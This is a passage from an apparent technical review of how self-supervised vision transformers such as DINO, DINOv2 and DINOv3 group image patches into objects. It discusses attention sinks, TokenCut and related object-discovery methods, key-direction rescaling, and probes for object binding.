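The softmax in the attention formula may be a common cause. It makes the weights add up to one, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. It can put that weight on a token whose value is close to zero, or whose value is always the same and so acts as a constant. Darcet and colleagues saw signs of this in OpenCLIP, where the stray patches stood out in the keys and queries but not in the values, so a head could attend to such a patch and copy almost nothing from it.

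Research on language models fits this account. According to Jiang and colleagues, Sun and colleagues traced sinks to extremely large activations, also found such activations in vision transformers, and proposed the additional key and value as a substitute for them in both kinds of model. Jiang and colleagues' result with OpenCLIP supports that proposal for images, but they left language models to future work.

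The memory explanation does not work for GPT-type models. Their first token can attend only to itself, so its vector is the same whatever text follows and cannot store anything about that text. If a single explanation covers both kinds of model, it must be that the token provides a constant. The experiments with replaced registers make that explanation more likely for images too.

Even if the stray patches in vision models and the first token in GPT-type models serve the same function, they may not have the same origin. All these models use the softmax, but the original DINO has no stray patches, so the softmax cannot be the whole cause. The locations also differ. In a GPT-type model, the first token is a convenient fixed choice because it is the only one that every other token can attend to, while vision models use uninformative patches that change from image to image. Baxevanakis and colleagues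 regard the cause of the stray patches as an open question, and Darcet and colleagues concluded only that model size, length of training and training method all seem to matter.

BERT's [SEP] is harder to classify because it can attend to the whole text and could store a summary of it. Replacing its contents with those from another text, as Parodi and colleagues did with registers, would show whether BERT's heads use such a summary or attend to [SEP] only because their attention weight has to go somewhere.

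## Finding objects from the similarity between patches

A [CLS] map cannot show which patches belong together, and researchers who wanted to find objects with DINO soon turned to comparing the patches' vectors. If the network gives two patches on a dog similar vectors and a patch of lawn a different one, a clustering algorithm outside the network can use those similarities to separate the dog from the lawn, without using [CLS].

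### The limits of [CLS] maps

Such methods are usually scored by CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps some object's true box by at least half (the area shared by the two boxes divided by the total area they cover). Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021) used it to test DINO's [CLS] maps in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*. For each head in the last layer, they kept the 60% of patches with the highest weights and drew a box around the largest connected region. On the photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 (VOC07), the six heads of ViT-S/16 scored between 21.6 and 45.8, and only one scored above 37. Picking the box that overlaps most with the other five, which requires no labels, scored 46.1. This rule removes the need to know which head is best, but its box still fails the overlap test in more than half of the images.

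Their own method, LOST, reached 61.9 with the same network. Darcet and colleagues later used LOST to test registers. It compares the last-layer keys of all patches and starts from the patch that resembles the fewest others, assuming that an object covers less of the image than the background does. It then adds similar patches and draws a box around the result. The score depended heavily on the network. It fell to 16.9 with a vision transformer trained on category labels and to 36.8 with a convolutional network trained by DINO.

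### How TokenCut splits an image

LOST relies on a single starting patch. TokenCut, which Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, uses the whole table of similarities at once:

1. Run the image through DINO and record every patch's key in the last layer.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of keys, which is their dot product divided by their lengths. Link the two patches with weight 1 if the similarity is at least 0.2, and with weight 0.00001 otherwise.
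3. Split the patches into two sets so that few links run between the sets compared with the links each set has in total.
4. Decide which set is the object, keep one connected region of it and draw a box.

The third step minimises a quantity called the normalized cut. If A and B are the two sets, V is all the patches, and C(X, Y) adds up the link weights from patches in X to patches in Y, it is

$$\mathrm{Ncut}(A,B)=\frac{C(A,B)}{C(A,V)}+\frac{C(A,B)}{C(B,V)}$$

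Take six patches, of which 1 and 2 lie on a dog and 3 to 6 on grass. The two dog patches link to each other, and so do all the grass patches. Patches 2 and 3 also link, because the dog's muddy paw looks a little like the grass. Every patch links to itself. Ignoring the tiny weights, three possible splits give the following values:

| Patches in A | C(A, B) | C(A, V) | C(B, V) | Ncut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
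| 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 1, 2 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 0.26 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 10 | 12 | 0.55 |

The split between dog and grass has the lowest value of all 31 possible splits. The denominators are essential because splitting off patch 1 alone also cuts only one link, so just counting cut links would give the first two rows the same value.

A real image has far too many splits to try. At 480 by 480 pixels there are 900 patches. Wang and colleagues therefore use a standard approximation, which gives each patch a real number instead of assigning it to one of two sets. With E as the table of link weights and D as the diagonal table of each patch's total, they solve

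$$(D-E)\,y=\lambda D\,y$$

and take the solution y with the second smallest λ. (The smallest is zero, and its solution gives every patch the same number.) For the six patches above, y is about 1.00, 0.63, −0.08, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.29. The mean is 0.11, so cutting there puts patches 1 and 2 on one side and the grass on the other. TokenCut treats the side with the largest absolute value as the object, here the dog.

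TokenCut scored 68.8 on VOC07 with the same DINO network. Its threshold was 0.2, but values from 0 to 0.3 made little difference, with scores between 67.4 and 68.8. TokenCut also reached 66.2 with MoCo-v3, another network that learns by matching views of an image, so the result does not depend on DINO's particular loss.

The example also shows that much of the grouping comes from the algorithm. Patch 1 links to 2, and 2 links to 3, but 1 does not link to 3, so the links are not transitive and do not define groups. The cut creates the groups by putting every patch on one of two sides, so two dogs with similar keys tend to land on the same side. Wang and colleagues report that TokenCut misses one of the objects when several overlap. TokenCut compares pairs of patches, but its output is closer to selection than to a full grouping of the scene.

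### Comparing keys with keys

TokenCut compares the keys of different patches with each other, whereas an attention head compares one patch's query with another patch's key. TokenCut's success therefore shows that the keys contain information about objects, but not that any head groups patches by object when the network runs.

Siméoni and colleagues tried other comparisons in LOST. Values scored 50.5 and queries 30.8. The query-key product, added in both directions to make it symmetric, scored between 29.9 and 30.8, depending on how they carried out the later steps. At first sight, this suggests that real attention scores contain little information about objects.

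That conclusion would be too strong. All five variants that used queries had almost the same score, which suggests that the method failed in the same way each time. LOST links two patches when their product is positive, and this rule may suit keys but not queries. Zero has no special meaning for the query-key product, because adding the same number to all the scores in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged. A head can therefore behave identically whether its scores are positive or negative. A fair test would compare the attention weights or choose a separate threshold for each kind of vector.

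### Which heads contain the information

TokenCut joins the keys of all heads in the last layer into one long vector per patch. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, asked whether all these heads are useful and whether earlier layers have useful heads too. Their method, Object-DINO, computes three tables of patch similarities for every head in the network. One compares queries with queries, one keys with keys and one values with values. For each kind of vector r, scaled to length 1, the table is

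$$A_r=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{r\,r^{\top}}{\tau}\right),\qquad \tau=60$$

Object-DINO averages each head's three tables into a description of that head, then sorts all heads into five clusters. Despite the softmax, the tables are in practice rescaled similarities and look nothing like attention weights. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so after division by 60 the largest entry in a row can exceed the smallest by only about 3%.

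The method treats the cluster with the most last-layer heads as the object cluster. Across 4,000 COCO images, 4 of the 12 last-layer heads in DINOv3 rarely fell into this cluster, while many heads in layers 8 to 10 often did. In Rawlekar and colleagues' example, two of the four last-layer heads miss parts of a man and the other two include much of the background.

The selection rule assumes that object heads concentrate in the last layer, so the method cannot provide evidence that they do. Rawlekar and colleagues nevertheless cite the high share of last-layer heads as validation of the rule. The presence of heads from layers 8 to 10 is more informative because the rule does not guarantee it, but it shows only that these heads have tables similar to those of the chosen last-layer heads.

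Object discovery is a more independent check. Replacing TokenCut's links with similarities from the chosen heads raised CorLoc by 3.6 to 12.4 points across three datasets and two models, DINOv2 and DINOv3. On VOC07, DINOv3's score rose from 26.0 to 30.8, but only to 27.5 when using just the chosen heads of the last layer, so most of the gain came from earlier layers. The full method also replaces the comparison of keys with an average of three comparisons, so the gain isn't due to the choice of heads alone.

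The gains were also inconsistent in a later test. Lin, Qin and colleagues, whose study is covered in the next part, ran Object-DINO on six DINOv2 and DINOv3 models and found that it changed VOC07 scores by between −5.0 and +6.0 points. Their unmodified DINOv3 baselines scored 39.6 to 42.5, much higher than the earlier 26.0, which suggests that differences in the set-up matter as much as the method. All of these scores are well below the 68.8 that TokenCut reached with the original DINO.

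### White noise and the keys of newer models

Newer models are worse at this task, although they are generally stronger. *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic* (Lin, Qin and colleagues, 2026) traced the problem to a few directions in the keys. Pareidolia is the human tendency to see patterns such as faces in random shapes. The study tested for a comparable tendency by giving each model an image of white noise, in which every pixel's colour is random and independent of its neighbours. Such an image has no objects or spatial structure, so any smooth pattern across the patches must come from the model.

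The team recorded the last-layer keys of all patches and found the directions along which they varied most. Each direction gives every patch a coefficient c, and these can be drawn as a map. To test whether a map is smooth, they used Moran's I,

$$I=\frac{N}{W}\,\frac{\sum_{a,b}w_{ab}\,c_a c_b}{\sum_a c_a^{2}}$$

where N is the number of patches, w_ab is 1 if patches a and b are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all w_ab. For a row of four patches, the coefficients 1, 1, −1, −1 give I = 1/3, while 1, −1, 1, −1 give I = −1. On a large grid, a map without spatial structure has a value near 0 and a very smooth one has a value near 1.

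In the base-size DINOv3, the 13 strongest directions out of 768 formed smooth waves across the noise image. On natural photographs, these 13 directions accounted for 65% of the variance of the keys. In DINOv2, 62 directions accounted for 53%. The original DINO had only weak gradients, which accounted for little of the variance.

An invented example with two numbers per key shows how this can disrupt TokenCut. The first number follows a left-to-right pattern unrelated to the picture, and the second is positive for dog and negative for grass. A dog patch on the left has the key (3, 1), a dog patch on the right has (−3, 1), and a grass patch on the left has (3, −1). The two dog patches have a cosine similarity of −0.8, while the left dog patch and the grass beside it have a similarity of 0.8, so TokenCut links the wrong pair. Multiplying the first number in each key by 0.1 changes these similarities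 to about 0.83 and −0.83, and TokenCut then links the two dog patches.

The correction that Lin and colleagues propose works the same way. For each smooth direction j found on the noise image, with variance λ_j, they multiply the keys' coordinate along it by

$$\alpha_j=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{median}\ \lambda\ \text{of the remaining directions}}{\lambda_j}}$$

A direction with 100 times the median variance is thus multiplied by 0.1. The correction needs no training or labels, and the same factors apply to every image. The table shows CorLoc on VOC07 for base-size models. The second column shows the share of a model's response to noise that stays the same from one noise image to another.

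| Model | Recurring share | TokenCut | TokenCut, rescaled keys | [CLS] map | [CLS] map, rescaled keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.20 | 68.7 | – | – | – |
| DINOv2 | 0.75 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 14.4 | 48.8 |
| DINOv3 | 0.96 | 42.5 | 68.1 | 24.0 | 49.6 |

Several controls support the explanation. Rescaling the same number of random directions left DINOv3 at 42.6. When TokenCut ran on 50 different noise images, it returned the same box every time with DINOv3's keys, but the boxes varied with DINO's keys. Adding DINOv3's noise pattern to the keys of the original DINO lowered DINO's score to about DINOv3's level, and shuffling the pattern's positions before adding it lowered the score just as much. The harm therefore comes from how much of the variance these directions take up, and the smoothness of the waves only made the directions easy to find.

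The [CLS] results, which are in the paper's supplement, concern the kind of map that first made DINO well known. Lin and colleagues left the [CLS] query unchanged, recomputed its attention with the rescaled keys, averaged the heads, and drew a box around the largest region among the patches that held 60% of the weight. Without rescaling, DINOv3's map found an object in 24.0% of images even though DINOv3 has registers, so removing stray patches is not enough to give a model object-shaped [CLS] maps. With rescaling, it found an object in 49.6%, close to the 45.8% for the original DINO's best head, though the two tests differ in details. The rescaled map still scored almost 20 points below TokenCut on the same keys, which supports the decision to compare patches with each other.

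These tests change only what an observer reads from the network. DINOv3 normally runs with its original keys, and Lin and colleagues did not insert the rescaled ones and measure the effect on its output. The problem hardly exists for trained classifiers. A linear segmentation layer trained on DINOv3 scored 51.7 with or without rescaling, because it can learn to give the dominant directions little weight, which cosine similarity cannot do.

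The study also found a split between heads in DINOv3, where the smooth directions held 68–85% of the energy (the summed squares) of the keys in five of the 12 last-layer heads and 36–46% in the other seven. The head with the lowest share scored 71.5 by itself on held-out images, while all heads together scored 67.8 after rescaling. In DINOv2, every head had a share of at least 44%, and the head with the lowest share did no better than all heads together without rescaling. The heads that Object-DINO leaves out may be those with the largest share of these directions, which would make them poor for measuring similarity but not necessarily irrelevant to objects. Nobody has yet checked whether they are the same heads.

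### The role of the patch-level loss

DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine DINO's loss on [CLS] with a loss on individual patches that comes from a model called iBOT. Some patches are hidden from the student, and the patch loss trains it to predict the teacher's output for them from the visible patches.

Among 24 self-supervised models, the recurring share was 0.48 to 0.96 in those trained with any loss on individual patches and 0.08 to 0.24 in those trained with only an image-level loss. In both groups, the share rose to about 0.72 within the first third of the layers. It then fell only in the models without a patch loss.

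Since these models also differ in data and size, Lin and colleagues trained two small vision transformers on 100 ImageNet categories for 100 epochs. The runs used the same images in the same order and differed only in whether they included the patch-level loss. The model with the loss kept a high recurring share in its last layer and ended with a CorLoc 5.6 points lower, but its classification accuracy was higher, at 69.7% compared with 66.3%. The team also continued training a released iBOT model for 20,000 steps with and without the loss. Removing the loss made the pattern fade, and the model trained with the loss finished 8.4 points lower in object discovery.

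This is good evidence that the patch-level loss keeps the pattern in the last layer, but weaker evidence that it explains the whole decline from DINO to DINOv3. Each experiment has one pair of runs, and the gaps of 5.6 and 8.4 points are much smaller than the 26-point gap between the base-size DINO and DINOv3. Some heads can also still trace objects in a model trained with a patch-level loss. MAE has a recurring share of 0.67, but Walmer and colleagues found that its best [CLS] masks were comparable with DINO's.

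Lin and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict hidden patches learns strong expectations about what a patch should contain, and that these expectations become apparent when the image provides no useful information. BERT is trained similarly, by predicting hidden words. Next-word prediction also gives every position its own target. The study included no language models, so any conclusion about them is inference.

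The similarity between two word vectors may be a poor guide to whether the words refer to the same person. If a few directions that have little to do with the text dominate the vectors, "Ada" and "she" could look unrelated even though their vectors contain the information that links them. An experimenter could look for such directions by giving BERT many random sequences of words and measuring what stays the same in the vectors at each position. Random words still have meanings, unlike random pixels, so the test would be less clean than it is with images.

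The parallel is much less informative about coreference heads. A coreference head matches queries with keys, and training can shape the query and key matrices so that the dominant directions hardly affect the match. Training a model to predict hidden words may even encourage useful links, since finding "Ada" helps it fill the gap in "Ada said ___ won". The patch-level loss could similarly encourage a patch to attend to other patches of the same object, while making raw key similarity worse for finding objects. A model whose keys are bad for clustering can therefore still have heads that group patches by object or point to the right antecedent.

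### Low-level similarity or whole objects

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) hold that self-attention groups patches by similarity in low-level features such as colour. On that view, a head that seems to find a dog might only be finding brown patches. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* cites their work as showing some perceptual grouping in models trained with labels, and makes a stronger claim for self-supervised models.

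The evidence comes from an experiment with 72 students. In each trial, the student saw a COCO photograph with one dot at the centre and another elsewhere, and pressed a button to say whether both were on the same object. The dots were equally far apart in the "same" and "different" trials, so students could not infer the answer from distance. They were right 90% of the time and were fastest when the dots were close together on one object.

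The model of this task starts from the patch under the central dot and adds neighbouring patches whose vectors are similar enough to pass a threshold. It then averages the similarities over the patches it has so far, lowers the threshold and repeats. It predicts the students' reaction time from the number of steps it takes to reach the other dot, but does not predict which answer they give.

Over 1,020 trials, the best rank correlation with the average reaction time was 0.25, using DINOv2's queries. The original DINO reached up to 0.23, and two convolutional networks reached 0.10 and 0.12. These correlations are weak, well below the agreement between two halves of the student group. The model also made a systematic error by taking longer when dots on different objects were further apart, whereas distance made little difference to people.

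A separate measure from the same study captures how well similarity to one patch distinguishes the rest of its object from everything else. It is the area under a curve that covers all possible thresholds, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The original DINO scored 0.80 with either keys or queries, which supports the suspicion that LOST's poor result with queries came from its fixed threshold. The convolutional networks scored about 0.61, even though one of them was also trained with DINO.

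These results make a purely low-level account less likely but do not rule it out. Convolutional networks also respond to colour and texture, so we would expect them to do better if those features were enough. But parts of one object often share a colour, and the study did not separate the effect of shared colour from that of belonging to the same object. A decisive test would place objects whose parts differ in colour next to other objects with matching colours. The disagreement may also come partly from using different models, since the claim about low-level grouping is based on attention in supervised networks, while the comparison with human data uses vectors from self-supervised ones.

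Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, returned to the two-dot task with a trained readout. They took the last-layer vectors of the two patches and trained a small network on about 30,000 other examples to answer "same" or "different". The ranking of models was the reverse of TokenCut's:

| Base-size model | TokenCut on VOC07 | Area under the curve, best of keys and queries | Trained readout |
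|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7 | 0.80 | 76.5% |
| MAE | – | 0.85 | 80.7% |
| DINOv2 | 47.7 | 0.88 | 89.0% |
| DINOv3 | 42.5 | – | 91.9% |

Supervised transformers scored 71–72% with the readout. DINOv3's 91.9% cannot come from position alone, because the distances matched. Its vectors contain much information about which patches share an object, and a trained readout can ignore the directions that cause errors in TokenCut.

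The area under the curve is harder to reconcile with TokenCut, because it involves no training and DINOv3 also came first when Adeli and colleagues computed it from the last layer's output vectors. This may be because the measure does not control for distance. Smooth waves make nearby patches similar, and much of an object lies near any dot placed on it. The pattern that spoils a cut of the whole image could therefore improve this score. That might also explain why Adeli and colleagues found DINOv3's 12 last-layer heads about equally good, in contrast to the splits in the other two studies. Repeating the measurement with rescaled vectors would test this.

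Adeli and colleagues also fine-tuned four supervised networks to reproduce DINOv3's patch similarities while still classifying images, and the readout's accuracy rose by about 8 to 18 points. Two of the four were convolutional networks, which have no attention heads. These improved too, though less than the transformers. A network can therefore represent which patches belong to the same object without attention heads.

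## Whether the network records which patches belong to the same object

The readout that Adeli and colleagues trained shows that patch vectors contain information about which patches share an object. It doesn't show how the vectors encode this information, in which layers, or whether attention heads use it. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, by Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), addresses these questions by probing for IsSameObject, the relation between two patches on the same object.

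### Four ways to read the relation

Each probe takes the vectors x and y of two patches from the same layer and outputs the probability that both lie on one object. Li and colleagues compared four forms:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{linear:}\quad & \sigma(Wx+Wy+b)\\
\text{diagonal quadratic:}\quad & \sigma(x^{\top}D\,y+b)\\
\text{full quadratic:}\quad & \sigma(x^{\top}W_1^{\top}W_2\,y+b)\\
\text{pointwise:}\quad & p^{\top}q
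\end{aligned}$$

The function σ converts any number into a probability, and b is a learned constant. The linear probe scores each vector with the row of weights W and adds the two scores. The diagonal probe multiplies each coordinate of x by the same coordinate of y, while the full quadratic probe can multiply every coordinate of x by every coordinate of y. The pointwise probe assigns each patch to a category, or to a numbered object in the image, and compares the two resulting lists of probabilities, p and q.

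Adding a score from each patch cannot show whether two patches belong to the same object. Suppose an image contains two dogs, and one coordinate of the patch vectors is 1 on the first dog and −1 on the second. Adding this coordinate for two patches gives 2 if both are on the first dog, −2 if both are on the second, and 0 if they are on different dogs. Because 0 lies between 2 and −2, no single threshold separates the different-dog pair from both same-dog pairs. Multiplying the coordinates gives 1 for both same-dog pairs and −1 for the different-dog pair, so a single threshold can separate them.

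In DINOv2-Large, the full quadratic probe was the most accurate of the four from the middle layers onwards. It beat the diagonal probe, so the information about which patches belong to the same object is probably not confined to a few dedicated coordinates. The vectors also seem to contain more than the kind of thing each patch shows, since the full probe beat the comparison of categories.

### The resemblance to queries and keys

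IsSameObject is symmetric, so the probe has to give the same answer when x and y swap places. Li and colleagues get this by making W₂ a copy of W₁ in which some rows have the opposite sign. If w_k is the k-th row of W₁ and s_k is either 1 or −1, the score inside σ is

$$\sum_k s_k\,(w_k\cdot x)(w_k\cdot y)+b$$

Like a quadratic probe, an attention head computes its raw score by multiplying projections of one token's vector by projections of another's. So if a quadratic probe succeeds at some layer, a head in the next layer could compute roughly the same relation by using W₁ as its query matrix and W₂ as its key matrix, provided that W₁ needs no more rows than a query has entries.

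An attention head that scored pairs of patches linearly, as the linear probe does, could not group them by object. If the score were Wx + Wy + b, then Wx and b would be the same for every patch y that x can read from, and the softmax would cancel them. Only Wy would remain, so all patches would attend to the same places. To group patches, the head needs a score that includes products of x's and y's features.

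This doesn't mean that any head computes the relation, because the probe learned its matrices from labelled objects, while the network learned its own without labels.

### Accuracy in four kinds of model

Li and colleagues trained the probes on ADE20K, a dataset of photographs in which people have outlined the objects. They sampled 64 patches from each image and used every pair. Most pairs lie on different objects, so always predicting "different" gives a baseline accuracy of 72.6%. The table shows the best layer of each large model, with depth running from 0 to 1. The third column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the trained probe removes.

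| Model | Accuracy | Errors removed | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2% | 64% | 0.78 |
| Supervised | 84.2% | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9% | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3% | 14% | 0.13 |

A rule that applies one learned threshold to the distance between two patch embeddings scored 77.2%, and MAE did slightly worse. Li and colleagues conclude that networks acquire object binding through particular training objectives, not automatically from the transformer design.

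The abstract on the conference's website reports a reliable signal in MAE and a much weaker one in supervised models. The latest version of the paper, which contains the figures above, reports the reverse in both its abstract and its results.

The comparison also somewhat favours DINOv2, which processed each image whole at 518 pixels. CLIP takes 224-pixel inputs, so Li and colleagues cut each image into several crops and ran CLIP on each crop separately. Two patches of the same sofa could fall in different crops, and then neither could attend to the other. This may explain part of DINOv2's lead, but probably not the gap between MAE and the supervised model, which both take 224-pixel inputs.

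### Identical cars

To test how finely the network distinguishes objects, Li and colleagues built an image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe linked patches that looked alike, such as those on a red car's body and the boat's red hull. In the middle layers, it linked patches of the same individual object. Towards the final layers, it increasingly grouped all the red cars together.

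A simpler image with two identical cars and a boat showed the same pattern. Before layer 12 of 24, the scores for pairs with one patch on each car were mostly near 0, which is correct. By the last layer, many were near 1. Another probe, trained to read a patch's coordinates from its vector, became clearly less accurate around layer 21. Two identical patches differ only in position at the input, so the scores may rise because the network discards precise positions in its late layers.

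Li and colleagues also tried to isolate the record itself. They assume that a patch vector h is the sum of a feature part f and a binding part b, a decomposition they take from work on "binding IDs" in language models. For two matching patches on identical cars A and B, the feature parts should nearly cancel:

$$h_A-h_B\approx b_A-b_B$$

One test used four identical cars and subtracted the vectors of car A from those of the other three. The differences formed three separate clusters along three directions, which suggests that the record of which patches belong to the same object takes up few dimensions of the vectors. But the cars also stood in different places. Vectors that encoded only position would produce the same three clusters, because each car would differ from car A by a roughly constant amount. The test therefore doesn't show whether the vectors record which object a patch belongs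 to or only where that object is.

### Whether the network uses the record

If attention relied heavily on IsSameObject, patches with high probe scores should attend to each other in the next layer. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the correlation between score and attention weight was 0.163 in one example and 0.201 in another. Squaring these shows that a linear relation with the score accounts for about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention. Li and colleagues point out that attention has many other functions, but correlations this small still only weakly support their claim that the signal "actively guides attention".

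They then disrupted the layer-18 record of which patches belong to the same object. They used the probe's matrix to compute a binding vector for each patch, shuffled these vectors within each image, and retrained a linear layer to segment the image. Semantic segmentation labels each patch with a category, and instance segmentation also separates individual objects. Both scores measure how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones. A higher DINO loss is worse.

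| Binding vectors shuffled | Semantic segmentation | Instance segmentation | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 35.1% | 0.618 |
| Half | 41.0% | 31.4% | 0.659 |
| All | 39.2% | 28.2% | 0.675 |

Shuffling hurt instance segmentation more than semantic segmentation, as expected if the shuffled part helps distinguish individual objects. However, Li and colleagues did not report a control that shuffled an equally large but unrelated part of the vectors, so some of the damage may come from disturbing the vectors in any way. They also tried the opposite, replacing each patch's binding vector with the average over its true object. The instance segmentation score rose to 37.0%, which is not surprising because this operation adds information from the annotations. Li and colleagues list the lack of a proven causal link to performance among their paper's limitations.

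Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, looked for heads that help to create the record. Parts of one object often share a continuous outline, so for each head they measured how much attention a patch on the edge of a shape received from its neighbours on the same edge. They divided this by the attention the patch received after they rotated it to break the line. All the trained models had heads with high ratios, mostly in the first four layers. Broadly the same heads had high ratios on filled blobs, open curves and photographs.

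The team then replaced the output of each of the five heads with the highest ratios with its average, and tested a quadratic probe on images of two identical blobs. For at least one layer in each model, accuracy fell more on intact blobs than on blobs whose patches the team had rotated or rearranged. This effect was typically more selective than the effect of removing random heads. The experiment gives more direct evidence than a correlation, because it changes the heads and measures the effect on the record. The evidence is still preliminary, as Tartaglini and Lepori say. They show the layer with the most selective effect for each model, which favours a positive result. These heads also link only neighbouring patches, so binding a whole object would take several steps or other heads.

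### Distance, size and category

An overall accuracy hides which pairs the probe gets wrong. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, trained similar probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. For patches on the same object, the probability of the answer "same" fell with the distance d between them, measured in patches, and then levelled off:

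$$P(\text{same}\mid d)=a\,e^{-d/\lambda}+c$$

With DINOv3 on COCO images, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. The fitted λ was about 5.5 and the floor c about 0.43, so the part above the floor shrinks to 37% of its value every 5.5 patches. At a given distance, object size made little difference. For pairs 6 to 10 patches apart in DINOv3 on ADE20K, the probability was between 0.60 and 0.62 in all four size bands. Accuracy on same-object pairs still fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more, because larger objects contain more distant pairs.

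Singal found the decay with three types of probe and attributes it to the vectors, but part of it could come from how the probes were trained. Two patches of one object are usually closer together than two patches of different objects, and the training pairs were not matched for distance. A probe that can extract position could therefore improve its accuracy in training by labelling distant pairs "different". Training on distance-matched pairs would show how much of the decay remains.

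The floor of 0.43 is also hard to interpret by itself, because a probe with no information, trained on balanced pairs, would give 0.5. Unless different-object pairs at the same distance score lower, the floor doesn't show that distant patches are bound.

The result on categories is better supported. At the best layer of each model, the probe correctly separated two objects of the same category less often than two objects of different categories, by 13.5 points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3. The gap stayed at about 13 points after Singal matched the pairs for distance or for size. With plain cosine similarity, the gap was only 4.8 and 6.0 points, respectively. Singal suggests that the floor reflects this tendency to confuse objects of the same category, because the two tended to rise and fall together across layers. However, four layers in each of two models are too few to confirm this.

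The probe also grouped a part, such as a mug's handle, with the whole as readily as it grouped two patches of the whole. The probe was partly trained to do this, since ADE20K's outline of an object generally includes its parts. Occlusion first seemed to improve binding by 8 to 10 points, but the effect disappeared once Singal matched for size.

### Heads that keep two individuals apart

Telling apart two objects of the same category is a harder test of whether the network records individual objects, and Li and colleagues' data contain few such cases. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reconstructed their sampling and found that only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. It then ran a stricter test in which both patches in every pair lie on objects of the same category, and same-object and different-object pairs occur equally often at each distance and direction. Neither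 category nor relative position can therefore be used to tell whether two patches belong to the same object.

The study compared patches directly, without training a probe. It used the patch vectors and each head's queries, keys, values and attention weights, choosing the best head on one set of images and testing it on another. In DINOv2, attention weights separated individuals with an area under the curve of 0.80, against 0.56 for patch-vector similarity and 0.64 for values. In all eight models, some comparison based on queries, keys or attention separated individuals best. At the same heads, values were better at distinguishing categories. These heads therefore use information about the individual to determine which patches they attend to, but the information they copy from those patches is more about the category.

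In these heads, patches on one object tend to read from a common region. The study summarises this with an "address", the average position μ that a patch reads from:

$$\mu_i=\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,p_j$$

Here p_j is the row and column of patch j, and Ã_ij is the attention from patch i to patch j, rescaled so that the weights on image patches sum to one. A patch that gives half its weight to column 2 and half to column 4 of the same row has an address in column 3 of that row. In DINOv2, the head and torso of one person had similar addresses even though they look different. Two pixel-identical zebras had separate addresses. When the experimenters moved one zebra, its address moved by 4.7 patches on average and the other's by about 1.

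This may explain why IsSameObject correlates so weakly with attention. Two patches can belong together because they attend to the same third place, and measuring only the attention between them would miss this. In DINOv2, the overlap between two patches' attention maps identified individuals better than the attention between the patches did (0.87 against 0.80). Having exactly the same address is also an equivalence relation, even though each attention weight is directed. In practice, addresses are only similar, so obtaining groups still requires a clustering step.

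To test what determines where the head attends, the study averaged the keys at each position over many images. These averages vary smoothly with row and column, so a query can favour one region of the picture whatever it contains. In 215 scenes with several people, the experimenters changed the query of a patch on person A by the smallest amount that gave it the regional preference of a patch on person B. The attention to B minus the attention to A rose from −0.50 to 0.22, while random changes of the same size left it at −0.49. The regional preference in the query thus helps control where this head attends. Two later heads that also separate individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A, so the edit did not make the network as a whole treat the patch as part of B.

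The zebra and red car results seem to conflict, because the head that kept the zebras apart is in layer 10 of 12, and Li and colleagues' probe merged identical cars near the top of the network. The models differ in size, but the training pairs may matter more. If those pairs almost never include two objects of the same category, a probe is unlikely to learn to separate such objects and may miss information that a head can still use.

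### The disagreement about MAE

The [CLS] masks and the same-object probe rank models differently. MAE has masks comparable with DINO's, as Walmer and colleagues found, but a weak IsSameObject signal, while a supervised model has much worse masks in its late layers and a fairly strong signal. No single study has measured both on the same images, so this mismatch is an inference from work with different data, metrics and model sizes. Other tests of whether patches share an object make it look less general:

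| Test | MAE | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic probe, ADE20K (Li and colleagues) | 76.3% | 84.2% |
| Trained readout, matched distances (Adeli and colleagues) | 80.7% | 70.6–72.2% |
| Quadratic probe, two identical blobs (Tartaglini and Lepori) | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Attention, same category and matched offsets (*Objects as Addresses*) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The last row gives areas under the curve, and the others give accuracies. MAE is behind only in the first test, where category is a very strong clue. When *Objects as Addresses* applied Li and colleagues' way of choosing pairs to another set of photographs, knowing the categories alone gave an area under the curve of 0.95. Supervised networks are trained to name categories and MAE is not, so MAE may score low because it is poor at recognising what patches show, rather than because it fails to keep objects apart. The readout results fit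 this explanation less well, because the two dots could lie on objects of different categories, which should have helped the supervised models.

Singal's area under the curve of only 0.54 for MAE on COCO may do little to confirm MAE's weakness, because the check used one layer and one probe per model. *Objects as Addresses* found that closeness alone gives 0.79 on same-category pairs in COCO when the pairs are not matched for distance. MAE needs positions to reconstruct missing patches, so a probe that scores 0.54 has probably failed to extract even the position information. The choice of layer or the training of the probe is a likelier cause of the low score than a complete lack of information in MAE.

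The mismatch may be real for supervised models, whose late [CLS] heads stop following objects even though the accuracy of Li and colleagues' probe stayed roughly level across layers. This can happen because the probe compares patches with each other and does not depend on what [CLS] attends to.

### Binding colours to shapes

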